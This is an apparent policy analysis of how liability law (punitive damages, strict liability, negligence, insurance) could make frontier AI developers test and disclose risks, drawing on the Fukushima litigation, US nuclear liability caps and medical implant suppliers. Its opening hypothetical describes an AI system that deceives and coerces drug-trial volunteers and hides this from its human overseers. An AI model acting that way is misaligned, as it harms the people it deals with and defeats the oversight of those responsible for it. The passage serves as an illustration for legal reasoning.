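He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times their compensation.

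If the disaster happens, the developer with $10 billion leaves $40 billion of the harm unpaid, and 2 per cent of that is $800 million. Suppose the model also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a smaller, related accident that does $100 million of harm.

If the jury copied Weil's illustration, it would award $800 million in punitive damages after the smaller accident. But that accident has a one-in-ten chance of happening, so the developer's expected payment would be only $80 million, and the developer would still not test. The award would have to be $8 billion to raise the expected payment to $800 million.

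With an award of that size, and assuming that at most one of the two accidents happens, the developer's expected liability without testing is $1.01 billion, with $200 million from the disaster and $810 million from the smaller accident. If testing cuts both risks by 60 per cent, it reduces the developer's expected liability by about $606 million, so the developer tests.

However, the award is 80 times the compensation, and an American court would probably reduce it. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio satisfy due process, and it overturned one of 145 to 1. At nine to one, the award would be $900 million. Testing would then save the developer only $180 million, so the developer would not test. It would test only if the award exceeded $2.9 billion, or 29 times the compensation.

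The victims would have one good precedent in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993). The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, and several justices pointed out that the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. The same is true of any near miss. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and that would include most of the people an AI catastrophe would have hurt.

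Weil admits that courts dislike high multiples and that current law requires malice or recklessness. State courts and legislatures could remove the malice or recklessness requirement, as he proposes. The limit on high multiples is harder to remove because it comes from the Constitution.

The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. If it put the chance at 0.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the award would shrink to $800 million. Weil calls this a formidable challenge, but argues that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some such estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. This is fair, although the hindsight experiments suggest that jurors who have just heard about an accident would overestimate the chance.

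Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if near misses are unlikely. If the smaller accident had a 5 per cent chance of happening, the award would have to be $16 billion, which the developer could not pay. If the chance were below 3 per cent, the developer would not test even if a near miss would cost it everything it owned.

The same precautions must also reduce both risks. Suppose the developer could spend $100 million on a filter that cuts the chance of the smaller accident from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but does nothing about the disaster. Its expected costs would be about $460 million with the filter alone, $700 million with the testing alone and $550 million with both, so it would build the filter and skip the testing. The chance of disaster would still be 2 per cent, and there would be less chance of a warning.

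Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but this may be too optimistic about the filter. Customers complain about small failures, so developers already have plenty of reason to suppress the ones they know about. Suppressing them is often easier than finding out what other failures the same cause might produce.

### When a hindsight standard amounts to strict liability

Under a hindsight standard like the one in *Beshada*, the developer would be liable whenever the flaw caused harm, even if the testing had missed it, because nobody who knew about the flaw would have released the model without the cheap fix. A developer that can pay the damages therefore faces the same choice as under strict liability.

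In *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, Ben-Shahar (2005) reaches the same conclusion about products in general. A manufacturer that cannot anticipate a defect can do little to avoid liability under a hindsight test, so its liability is strict in practice.

The two rules give different results if no reasonable fix existed even with later knowledge. Suppose scientists later discover that every model of this kind has a 2 per cent chance of causing the disaster, that no test can tell which ones will, and that no training method can remove the danger. Suppose also that the model brings benefits worth $2.6 billion. A developer that had known all this could still reasonably have released it, because the expected harm was only $1 billion. It would owe nothing under the hindsight standard, like the seller of rabies vaccine in the New Jersey court's example, but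 would owe $50 billion under strict liability.

This result depends on how much knowledge the court imputes to the developer. If the court assumes the developer knew this particular model would cause the disaster, the reasonable choice was to keep it off the market, and the developer is liable after all. A court could make that assumption more easily for an AI model than for a vaccine, because every copy of the model has the same flaw, while a vaccine seller may know how many patients will react badly without knowing which ones.

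Strict liability does not distort the developer's precautions when none would have helped. As Ben-Shahar explains, an injurer that must pay for unpreventable harm gains nothing from extra care, because it would owe the same amount anyway. But the injurer may give up a useful activity altogether. In this example, the developer would face $1 billion in expected damages that it could not reduce, so it would release the model only if it expected to earn more than that from it.

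Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, examined how judging designs by what was learned later affects manufacturers' incentives, and cited the asbestos litigation as a prominent example. He later listed this work among several studies showing that liability for products that seemed safe at launch can hinder the introduction of safer products. This is a serious objection to a hindsight standard if the new model would have replaced something more dangerous.

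### Whether liability makes developers learn about risks

So far the developer has known that the chance of a flaw is 2 per cent. A developer that honestly could not foresee the disaster might put the chance at 0.1 per cent. Even under strict liability, it would then expect testing to save it only $30 million, so it would skip the tests. Testing would seem worthwhile only if the developer believed the chance was above 1 per cent.

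The best economic argument for the foreseeability defence is probably that the threat of damages cannot deter people who do not expect to cause harm, so making them pay may only add legal costs. Ben-Shahar credits this argument to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi and explains why it does not cover every unforeseen harm.

People often know that an activity is dangerous without knowing how it will go wrong. Ben-Shahar's example is someone who hands a loaded gun to a child. Many of the possible accidents are unforeseeable, but liability for all of them still gives people a reason not to hand over the gun. A frontier developer is in a similar position if it knows that its models often do things nobody expected.

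Liability also affects what people foresee, because they have more reason to find out about unlikely harms if they are liable for them. Ben-Shahar therefore concludes that the law should excuse injurers only for risks that would have been too expensive to foresee. Courts would include the cost of finding out about a risk when deciding whether a precaution was worthwhile.

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) found that, without insurance, strict liability leads injurers to gather the right amount of information. To see why, suppose the 2 per cent figure is an average, with half of new models having a 4 per cent chance of the flaw and the other half having none. A $50 million study would show which kind the developer has.

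Without the study, a solvent developer under strict liability would test the model whether or not it was risky, at an expected cost of $700 million, including the remaining harm. With the study, it would test the model only if it was risky, and its expected cost would fall to $550 million, plus $50 million for the study. The developer therefore gains a net $100 million from learning about the risk, and society gains the same amount.

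A developer that can rely on the foreseeability defence gains nothing from the study, because it would not test or pay in any case. The study is also useless to a strictly liable developer with $10 billion. Even if it learned that its model had a 4 per cent chance of the flaw, testing would save it only $240 million, which is less than the testing would cost. The New Jersey court's argument that strict liability encourages safety research therefore holds for companies that can pay for the harm, but not for those that would go bankrupt first.

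### Benefits to people other than the developer

Now suppose the developer would earn $600 million from the model, before paying for testing or damages, and other people would gain $2 billion in benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Economists call these external benefits. If the developer tests and releases the model, society gains $2.6 billion and loses $700 million, for a net gain of $1.9 billion.

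A solvent developer under strict liability ignores the $2 billion, because none of it is the developer's. It compares earnings of $600 million with costs of $700 million and decides not to release the model. The table shows the outcome under each rule, excluding the small harm from the near-miss accident.

| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's expected profit | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
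| Negligence, flaw counts as unforeseeable | Releases without testing | $600 million | $1.6 billion |
| Negligence, court requires the testing | Tests and releases | $300 million | $1.9 billion |
| Strict liability, developer can pay | Does not release | None | None |
| Strict liability, developer has $10 billion | Releases without testing | $400 million | $1.6 billion |
| Strict liability with $10 billion, plus $8 billion punitive award | Does not release | None | None |

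Negligence does best here if the court can judge the testing correctly. But the ranking depends on the size of the external benefits. If other people would gain only $50 million, the model would do more harm than good even after testing. A developer under negligence would still release it, because it would earn $600 million and pay only for the testing. Strict liability on a developer that could pay the damages would rightly keep the model off the market.

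A central point in Ramakrishnan's case against strict liability is that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's leading AI systems, will foreseeably benefit many people besides their developers. A court applying negligence can weigh those benefits when it decides whether a release was reasonable. Under strict liability they do not count, so he fears that developers would make poor choices about whether and how to offer their models' most powerful abilities. One could imagine a developer withholding a model that finds weaknesses in software because criminals might misuse it, even though many more people would use it to repair their own systems.

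Weil had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2024, in a reply to the article that Ramakrishnan wrote with van der Merwe and Anderljung. He does not think the benefits of AI justify letting developers impose its risks on others. If an activity has external benefits, he argues, governments should pay for them directly through grants, tax credits or prizes.

In this example, a grant of slightly more than $100 million would be enough to get the developer to test and release the model, and the developer would still compensate the victims if the flaw got through. Excusing the developer from liability would also be a subsidy, but the victims would pay for it, and the largest subsidies would go to the most dangerous models, whether or not they were useful.

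This is a good reply if governments can identify the right models and pay in time. Weil notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies, and admits that people can reasonably dispute how well they are targeted. A government would have to know that the $2 billion of benefits exists, and benefits that nobody pays for are hard to measure.

He also argues that if developers can make their models much safer without losing much of the benefit, liability will mostly lead them to do so. But in the example, a worthwhile precaution does not reduce the benefits at all, and the solvent developer still withholds the model because of the $400 million of expected harm that remains after testing. The history of medical implants provides some evidence on whether companies really abandon useful products for this reason.

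The table also leaves out fairness to the victims. Under negligence, if a developer does the required testing and it misses the flaw, the victims bear the whole $50 billion loss. Ramakrishnan's article mostly sets aside justice between the parties, partly because he thinks preventing harm and preserving benefits may matter far more when the risks are enormous. Someone who thinks the company that profits from a risk should always pay for the resulting harm could accept every figure in the table and still prefer strict liability.

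### The incentive not to investigate or disclose

Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that the prospect of being sued discourages developers from looking for new dangers in their models and telling others about them. Society relies heavily on developers to do both. He argues that no change to the liability rules can adequately solve this problem. The objection therefore applies to negligence as well as strict liability.

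In the example, the developer has the strongest incentive not to investigate where it can use the foreseeability defence, because finding even a hint of the flaw would weaken that defence. Strict liability therefore seems better than negligence at encouraging investigation before release, at least for a developer that can pay. But under either rule, publishing the developer's findings can help victims prove what injured them.

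The incentives are worse once the model is on the market. Ben-Shahar's preliminary draft on recalls considers a manufacturer that privately learns that its product may be dangerous. A recall would prevent future injuries, but it would also alert people who had already been harmed and had blamed something else. When Bayer withdrew its cholesterol drug Baycol, nobody had yet sued over it, but within a year there were close to 15,000 lawsuits.

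Suppose that, some months after release, our developer sees signs of a different problem that outsiders haven't seen. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model has been corrupting customers' records. If so, it has already done $4 billion of harm and will do another $2 billion if it stays on sale. Only a quarter of the affected customers would trace the damage to the model and sue.

If the developer keeps quiet, it expects to pay 10 per cent of a quarter of $6 billion, or $150 million. If it withdraws the model and explains why, all the affected customers will sue over the harm already done, at an expected cost of $400 million. So it keeps quiet, although withdrawing the model would prevent $200 million of expected harm. Doubling the damages would double what it saves by keeping quiet, from $250 million to $500 million. This illustrates Ben-Shahar's conclusion that heavier liability can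 make manufacturers leave a dangerous product on the market for longer. A manufacturer also has less reason to pay for research into a danger if it does not intend to act on the results.

Weil's punitive damages could make this problem worse. His proposal relies on near misses becoming public, but an $8 billion award would give the developer a strong reason to hide the smaller accident. The developer could offer the victims ten times their $100 million loss to settle in secret and still save $7.1 billion.

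His 2024 article does not discuss the effect on disclosure. His insurance requirement might help, because a developer would have to convince an insurer that its model was safe before releasing it. Ben-Shahar's remedy is to reduce manufacturers' liability, perhaps significantly, for example by changing what evidence courts will hear. That would encourage recalls, but would leave some victims with less compensation and could weaken the incentive to test before release.

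Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation before release is urgent, with government bodies or credibly neutral experts making sure developers investigate and reduce the risks. In the example, a regulator could order the $300 million of testing from every developer, including those with only $10 billion. But testing is worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is above 1 per cent, and a regulator that could not tell which models were dangerous would waste money on safe ones. Weil thinks regulators are badly placed to judge this, because they have to decide earlier than a jury and know less about the technology than developers do.

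Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* assumes that regulators do not know enough about each party's risk and that liability is too weak when injurers escape lawsuits or cannot pay. Under these assumptions, using both is generally better than relying on one. A regulator might therefore require some basic testing of every model and leave liability to encourage more care from developers that know their models are unusually dangerous. Those developers would still need enough assets for the threat of damages to affect them.

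## Fukushima: strict operator liability beside fault-based claims

Japan had both strict liability and a licensing regulator for nuclear power when a tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. The water knocked out the emergency generators, the three reactors that had been running lost their cooling, and their fuel overheated. About 470,000 people had to leave their homes in the first days of the disaster, according to VnExpress' *Japan's top court says govt not responsible for Fukushima damage*.

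Evacuees, shareholders and prosecutors went to court over the Fukushima accident under different rules. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owed compensation whether or not anyone could have foreseen the tsunami, while the state and TEPCO's executives were liable only if someone proved they were at fault. The courts spent more than a decade on what the state and the executives could have foreseen or prevented.

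### Liability without fault, for the operator alone

Under Japan's *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961), a nuclear operator is liable for the damage its reactors cause, however careful it was. Nobody else is liable to the victims under the Act, so they cannot sue the firm that built the reactor or supplied a faulty pump. This rule, called channelling, spares victims from working out which of many companies was responsible, and means that only one company has to insure against the accident. The operator can recover what it pays from a third party only if that party caused the damage on purpose, unless the two agreed otherwise by contract.

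The Act does not cap the liability of a Japanese nuclear power station's operator, but it does require the operator to hold a minimum amount of financial cover. In 2011 the minimum was 120 billion yen per site. Parliament had recently doubled it from 60 billion, as World Nuclear News reported in *Japan revises nuclear liability laws*. Anyone who runs a reactor without this cover risks up to a year in prison.

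Most operators meet the requirement by buying liability insurance and paying the government a fee to cover losses that the insurance excludes. Private insurers excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the 120 billion yen for Fukushima had to come from the government. When damages exceed that sum, the government gives the operator whatever aid it thinks necessary, within limits that parliament approves.

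### The exemption for exceptional disasters

A nuclear operator is not liable for damage from "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, the largest ever recorded in Japan and the fourth largest in the world. An earthquake that large seems to fit the exception.

The government nevertheless said within weeks that the exemption did not apply. It read the exemption as covering only disasters beyond anything people had imagined, and large tsunamis had struck Japan's north-east coast before, including in 869 and 1896. TEPCO did not insist on the exemption, and had good reason not to. If it had claimed the exemption and lost, it would have owed trillions of yen and needed aid from the government it had just opposed, and the Act leaves the amount of aid to the government and parliament.

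An exemption like this brings something close to the foreseeability defence back into strict liability. For example, if a strict liability law for AI excused developers from liability for harm caused by an exceptional attack by a foreign state, they would argue that the attack was exceptional instead of arguing that it was unforeseeable.

### What the experts had predicted

In July 2002, a government committee of earthquake researchers published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, on the seabed off the north-east coast. The committee thought that an earthquake like the one in 1896 could happen anywhere near the trench, and put the chance of one within 30 years at about 20 per cent. *The TEPCO Shareholders' Lawsuit* (Kaido, 2022) reports that the figure for the stretch off Fukushima was 6 per cent. Kaido represented shareholders who sued TEPCO's executives, so his account is partisan,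 but detailed.

In 2008, a TEPCO affiliate calculated what such an earthquake would do to the plant. The calculation gave a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the south-east edge of the site. The main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above sea level, and the water near reactor 4 would be up to 2.6 metres deep. TEPCO's civil engineers proposed countermeasures that summer. Sakae Muto, an executive in the nuclear division, rejected them and had the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the assessment first. TEPCO had taken no countermeasures when the tsunami struck.

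The real wave was far bigger than the one in the 2008 calculation. The earthquake released more than 20 times the energy that the committee had assumed. Water around the main buildings reached 5.5 metres, and it also came over the east side of the site, which that calculation had shown as dry.

TEPCO had therefore calculated a different flood from the one that occurred, and whether the flood was foreseeable again depends on how abstractly it is described, the choice Abungu identifies. A tsunami higher than the site was foreseeable, since TEPCO had a report describing one, but a magnitude 9 earthquake that sent water in from two sides was much less foreseeable.

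Hand's formula gives a rough estimate of the expected loss from waiting for more research. A 6 per cent chance over 30 years is about 0.2 per cent a year. A Tokyo court later put TEPCO's losses at 13.3 trillion yen. If every such tsunami would have caused an accident on that scale, each year without protection carried an expected loss of about 27 billion yen. That is probably too high, because the smaller predicted wave might have done much less damage. It also relies on a loss figure that nobody had in 2008. Even so, the expected loss would have justified a good deal of work on doors and walls.

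### Whether the state could have prevented the accident

Evacuees sued the state for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant against a tsunami. The Sendai High Court agreed with them in 2020, holding that by the end of 2002 the responsible minister could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site, and should have ordered countermeasures by the end of 2006.

The Supreme Court of Japan reversed this in June 2022, with one of the four judges dissenting (*Judgments of the Supreme Court*, 2022). The majority decided the case on causation, though people often describe the ruling as a decision about foresight. It reasoned that if the minister had given the order, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall based on the 2008 calculation. That wall would have protected mainly the south-east side, and the real tsunami would probably have flooded the site anyway. The careless defendant in the 1918 flood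 case that Ben-Shahar describes escaped liability for the same reason.

Justice Kanno, who agreed with the majority, considered the claim that TEPCO should have made the buildings watertight. He wrote that no expert seems to have seriously argued before the accident that a seawall was not enough, and he thought this idea came from knowledge gained afterwards. He compared the claim to suing a hospital for not using a treatment that other hospitals had not adopted either. Kanno accepted that a defendant who knew of a danger could plead ignorance of the remedy, a question New Jersey's judges had left open.

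Justice Kusano applied a test more generous to the evacuees. He thought there was at least a case for holding the state liable if the plant would have failed even in an earthquake only as big as the committee predicted. He went through the reactors one by one and concluded that they would probably have kept their outside power or soon recovered it, so the plant would probably have survived the predicted wave without a wall. The wall would not have stopped the real wave. Kusano was "filled with horror" at how much this depended on luck. For instance, reactor 3 happened to be drawing its power through reactor 2 on the day of the earthquake.

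If outside researchers had demonstrated a mild version of a failure, an AI developer could borrow the majority's argument and say that any test designed for the mild version would have missed the severe one. But experts could still run such a test, whereas the judges could only guess how a seawall that was never built would have performed.

Justice Miura dissented, reading the law as requiring the minister to act on the latest science as quickly as possible to prevent even extremely rare disasters. Lower courts have followed the majority. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* records that on 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more suits in which high courts had ordered TEPCO to pay and cleared the state.

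### Whether the executives could have foreseen it

Three former executives also stood trial for professional negligence, over injuries at the plant and the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge them, but a review panel twice voted to prosecute. CNIC's *News Watch*, published by a Japanese anti-nuclear group, reports that a court acquitted them in 2019, an appeal failed in 2023, and the Supreme Court issued its final ruling in March 2025. By then one of the three, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died.

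This time the Supreme Court based its decision on foreseeability, holding that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size, as Newsday reported. The judges did not think the 2002 assessment would have made people see a giant tsunami as a realistic possibility.

The courts disagreed about the same evidence in the shareholders' suit. Forty-two shareholders sued five former executives on TEPCO's behalf, so any damages would have gone to the company. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the executives to pay 13.3 trillion yen, or about $97 billion. Nuclear Engineering International describes this as probably the largest award ever made by a Japanese court.

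The District Court trusted the 2002 assessment because a state body had produced it with many of the country's leading researchers. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *'Angry' court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs' inaction* (2022), the judges held that a nuclear operator must prevent a severe accident even if the chance is remote. They accepted that Muto might have had some reason to ask for more research, but research and a seawall would take years, and he had left the plant unprotected in the meantime.

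As Kaido explains, the District Court also found that TEPCO could have made the important rooms watertight before March 2011, and that three other Japanese nuclear sites had taken such measures. This is hard to reconcile with Kanno's view that waterproofing was only thought of after the accident. The judges answered the possible objection that this was hindsight by saying that TEPCO's failure to imagine a severe accident was itself a fault that existed before the accident.

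The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025. Its presiding judge said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that the assessment was not a sufficient basis for rushing into construction work, and that the tsunami was "not foreseeable". The law professor Hamabe (2025) adds in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* that the court relied on the uncertainty of the science and on the fact that other government agencies had not used the assessment in their disaster planning. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court.

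Hamabe would have excused the executives if nobody had told them of the risk. But they did know, and in his view they sought other experts who would justify delay. This is a strong criticism, at least where the precaution is cheap. A disputed forecast may not justify shutting down a power station, but much weaker evidence would justify installing watertight doors. If the High Court's approach stands, an executive who receives bad news can commission another study and be reasonably safe from liability until it arrives. Managers at an AI company could do the same with a worrying result from their own safety team.

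### Who paid the victims

None of these rulings released TEPCO from paying its victims. In March 2022, the Supreme Court upheld an order for it to pay about 3,700 people a total of 1.4 billion yen, and other suits have continued through 2026. The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reported a settlement in August. On 16 October, the Sendai High Court ordered TEPCO to pay in another case, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). Caixin also reported that more than 22,600 people were still living as evacuees in May.

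Strict liability settles who pays but leaves much else open to dispute. In an Osaka case decided on 2 September, 221 evacuees sought 2.9 billion yen, according to 张 (2026) in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) adds that only 103 of them won damages, which totalled about 90 million yen, or roughly 3 per cent of the claim.

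Most of the compensation did not depend on these lawsuits. In 2022, the District Court ordered the executives to pay 13.3 trillion yen. CNIC attributes 1.6 trillion of this to decommissioning and 4.6 trillion to decontamination and similar work. This leaves about 7.1 trillion for TEPCO's compensation to victims, almost 60 times the 120 billion yen of compulsory cover.

Under the Government of Japan's *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011), the state set up a corporation to help operators pay compensation promptly. By mid-2022, the corporation had given TEPCO about 10 trillion yen. The nuclear operators repay the money through annual contributions, with an extra charge for TEPCO, so electricity customers bear part of the cost. Kanno thought the public ought to share the cost, since the state had promoted nuclear power and the public had used the electricity.

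The victims did far better than those who depended on the Johns-Manville asbestos trust. It is less clear that strict liability made TEPCO more careful, since the company had been strictly liable without limit for decades and still postponed its tsunami defences. The judgment-proof problem may explain part of this, because TEPCO could not have paid for such an accident and could expect help from the state. The promise of state aid protected the victims, but it may also have weakened TEPCO's incentive to make the plant safer. Alternatively, the executives may not have believed the forecast, in which case they would not have spent money to avoid damages they did not expect to owe.

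### The American cap on nuclear liability

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear operators can owe. Since the start of 2024, each large reactor site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors contributing, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. Operators owe the victims nothing above that. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the money runs out, but has not committed to any particular amount.

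Victims generally sue under state law and might have to prove negligence. But operators must waive several defences if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a serious release of radiation with substantial damage outside the plant. They then cannot argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was careless, or claim governmental or charitable immunity. They also cannot rely on a state's time limit against a victim who sues within three years of learning of the injury and its cause. Because fault is no longer at issue, they cannot argue that the harm was unforeseeable either. The commission has never made such a declaration, even after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

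Critics regard the American cap as a subsidy for risk. Operators do not pay for damage above $16 billion, so critics argue that they have less reason to prevent the worst accidents and that nuclear electricity looks cheaper than it is. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that capping liability does not limit the actual harm. TEPCO's compensation to victims came to about $52 billion at the 2022 exchange rate, more than three times the American limit.

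The usual defense of the liability cap is that there would have been no nuclear industry without it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes companies in the 1950s that wanted to build reactors but feared claims worth more than everything they owned. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted a finding that two planned power stations would probably not be completed without the Price-Anderson Act, and upheld the Act's cap.

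This shows that the subsidy worked, but not that it was worth having or that a cap was necessary. Japan built more than 50 reactors without a cap, although the prospect of state aid may have reassured its operators almost as much as a cap would have. The public carries the largest losses under both systems, but Japan's victims had an unlimited claim against TEPCO, while American victims would have to wait for Congress to compensate them beyond the cap.

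### Nuclear liability as a model for AI

The most direct proposal to copy this system is Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). It would make frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would lose most defences based on their own care or the victim's conduct, much as under Price-Anderson. They would also have to carry insurance.

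Trout defends the cap because a company's assets already limit its liability in practice. A cap set well above those assets, with insurance to match, makes more money available than unlimited liability would. He expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap. He also doubts that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make developers any more careful, and thinks it would only discourage them from releasing models.

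That last claim depends on which precautions exist. A $200 billion cap would be more than enough to make the developer in the earlier example do its $300 million of testing. But if the flaw could do $1 trillion of harm, the developer would pay no more than $2.4 billion for a reduction in risk worth $12 billion to society. The cap therefore matters a great deal if that reduction requires precautions costing more than $2.4 billion.

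Insurance in Trout's scheme also addresses the problem that the developer that most underestimates the danger is likely to move fastest. A premium turns the vague future cost of a catastrophe into a bill that developer has to pay now. Trout also expects insurers to act almost like regulators. No single insurer could cover a catastrophe, so they would pool their money, as American nuclear insurers do. A pool has no competitors to undercut it, so it can afford to inspect its customers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

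His evidence from the American industry is encouraging. The nuclear insurers' pool sends engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with operators. The industry also has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's two top executives. Operators have reason to support such a body because they would all have to help pay for one another's accidents and suffer from the loss of public trust.

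Fukushima suggests a limit to this. Japan also had compulsory insurance, but private insurers did not cover tsunamis, so they had little reason to ask about TEPCO's seawall. If AI insurers exclude the strangest or largest failures and leave them to the government, there may be nobody with money at stake checking for them. Trout does want the government to cover risks that insurers cannot, and does not think insurance can replace regulation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* likewise concludes from nuclear disasters that only governments can reliably pay once claims exceed private capacity.

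Kierans and colleagues draw a different lesson from the accident and propose that AI developers document how they handle uncomfortable knowledge and the trade-offs they make. They cite research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of such knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before 2011. Given the High Court's ruling, these documents might not be enough to make executives liable, but they would make it harder to claim that nobody had raised the problem.

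The comparison with nuclear power has several limits, one of which is that AI harm is harder to define. Japan's Act can define nuclear damage by its physical cause, such as radiation or the toxic effects of nuclear fuel. AI harm has no such marker, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes about what counts as an insurable "AI incident". For example, 150 deaths from cancelled insulin orders might qualify, or they might be treated as an ordinary failure of business software. Price-Anderson leaves a similar question to an expert agency, and an AI scheme would probably need such an agency too.

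Insurers can also model how a reactor core might lose its cooling, even with few past accidents to learn from. Trout expects them to build similar models for AI, but this is difficult for a general-purpose system whose uses nobody can list. The operators of about 95 American reactors can share the cost of an accident, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. If five of them had to fill a $16 billion fund, each would owe more than $3 billion, possibly just after the same kind of failure had turned up in all their models.

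Channelling is also harder to justify for AI. TEPCO owned and ran the plant, whereas an AI developer may sell its model to thousands of businesses that use it in their own ways. Under channelling, a pharmacy chain in the insulin case that had switched off every human check would owe the victims nothing, and so would have less reason to switch the checks back on. Trout answers that customers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. This is plausible when the harm comes from a hidden flaw from training, but not when the customer has removed an obvious safeguard.

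The nuclear system also relies on licensing. The authorities know where every reactor is and who runs it, and can stop an uninsured operator from starting one. But an AI developer can copy a model in minutes and release it from another country. Unless regulators can refuse developers a licence, a legislature could require insurance and still find out only after an accident that the developer had none.

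## Medical implants: what liability did to innovation

In the early 1990s, many suppliers to American makers of medical implants stopped selling to the industry because they feared lawsuits. They had weaker protection than suppliers have under Japan's nuclear law, which bars victims from suing the company that supplied a faulty pump. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measures what happened to innovation after the implant suppliers withdrew.

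### DuPont and the jaw implants

Vitek, a Houston company, was the leading American maker of implants for the jaw joint. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved its implant in 1983 after expert panels reviewed clinical trials, and surgeons across the country liked it. Several years later, surgeons began to find that the implants were breaking up and the bone around them was wasting away. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Orders Recall of Jaw Implants* (1991) reported that Vitek had made as many as 30,000 of the recalled implants.

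Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. The bankruptcy produced a settlement fund of $22 million. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported 2,300 claimants, which works out to less than $10,000 each. Patients also sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied Vitek with Teflon. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the sales. It faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses.

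DuPont had a good defence. Since the 1950s it had told implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that they must rely on their own medical judgment. American courts usually protect the supplier of an ordinary material, partly because a company that sells to many industries cannot foresee the hazards of every use. An Oregon court nevertheless awarded one patient $468,000 because DuPont had failed to warn of the danger. The trade newsletter The Gray Sheet reported in *DuPont* that the company planned to appeal and said courts had dismissed 71 other cases. Galasso and Luo write that DuPont eventually won every suit that went to trial, so the Oregon verdict presumably did not survive.

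DuPont took ten years to win and spent more than $40 million, perhaps ten thousand times what it had earned from jaw implants. A supplier may therefore win in court with a defence based largely on what it could foresee and still be worse off than if it had never made the sale.

Patients with silicone breast implants were suing the suppliers of silicone at about the same time. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993, DuPont told customers it would phase out such sales within about a year. A survey at the time found that about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

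### Why suppliers left instead of charging more

Galasso and Luo explain the suppliers' choice with a simple model. Suppose the most that each implant maker would pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the material costs nothing to produce. The supplier earns most by charging $50, and half the makers buy. If each sale also brings $40 of expected liability, the most profitable price rises to $70, and only 30 per cent buy. Once the expected liability reaches $100, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves the market.

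In the model, fewer implant makers develop new products as the price rises, and none do once the supplier has left. But the supplier can continue its own research as long as revenue from its other customers covers the cost. That was clearly the case here, since sales of polymers for implants were worth about 0.005 per cent of the revenue from other industries.

A supplier could instead ask the implant maker to promise to cover any damages. That promise is worth little if the maker goes bankrupt, as Vitek did, so many of the suppliers that stayed in the market also demanded proof of insurance and other assets. Negotiating these terms with every small customer would probably have cost some suppliers more than the sales were worth.

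### The shortfall in implant patents

To test the model, Galasso and Luo collected 46,645 American medical device patents filed from 1985 to 1995. The patent office sorts these into narrow technical categories. They identified the implant patents by a computer search for terms such as "knee" or "stent" alongside words such as "implant". They counted a category as an implant category if at least 80 per cent of its patents were for implants, and about one in ten categories met that threshold.

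They compared these with other medical device categories before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants because patients and manufacturers had obvious reasons of their own to lose interest in them. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. From 1990 onwards, the average implant category produced about 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 it would have produced if it had kept pace with the other devices, a shortfall of 36 per cent.

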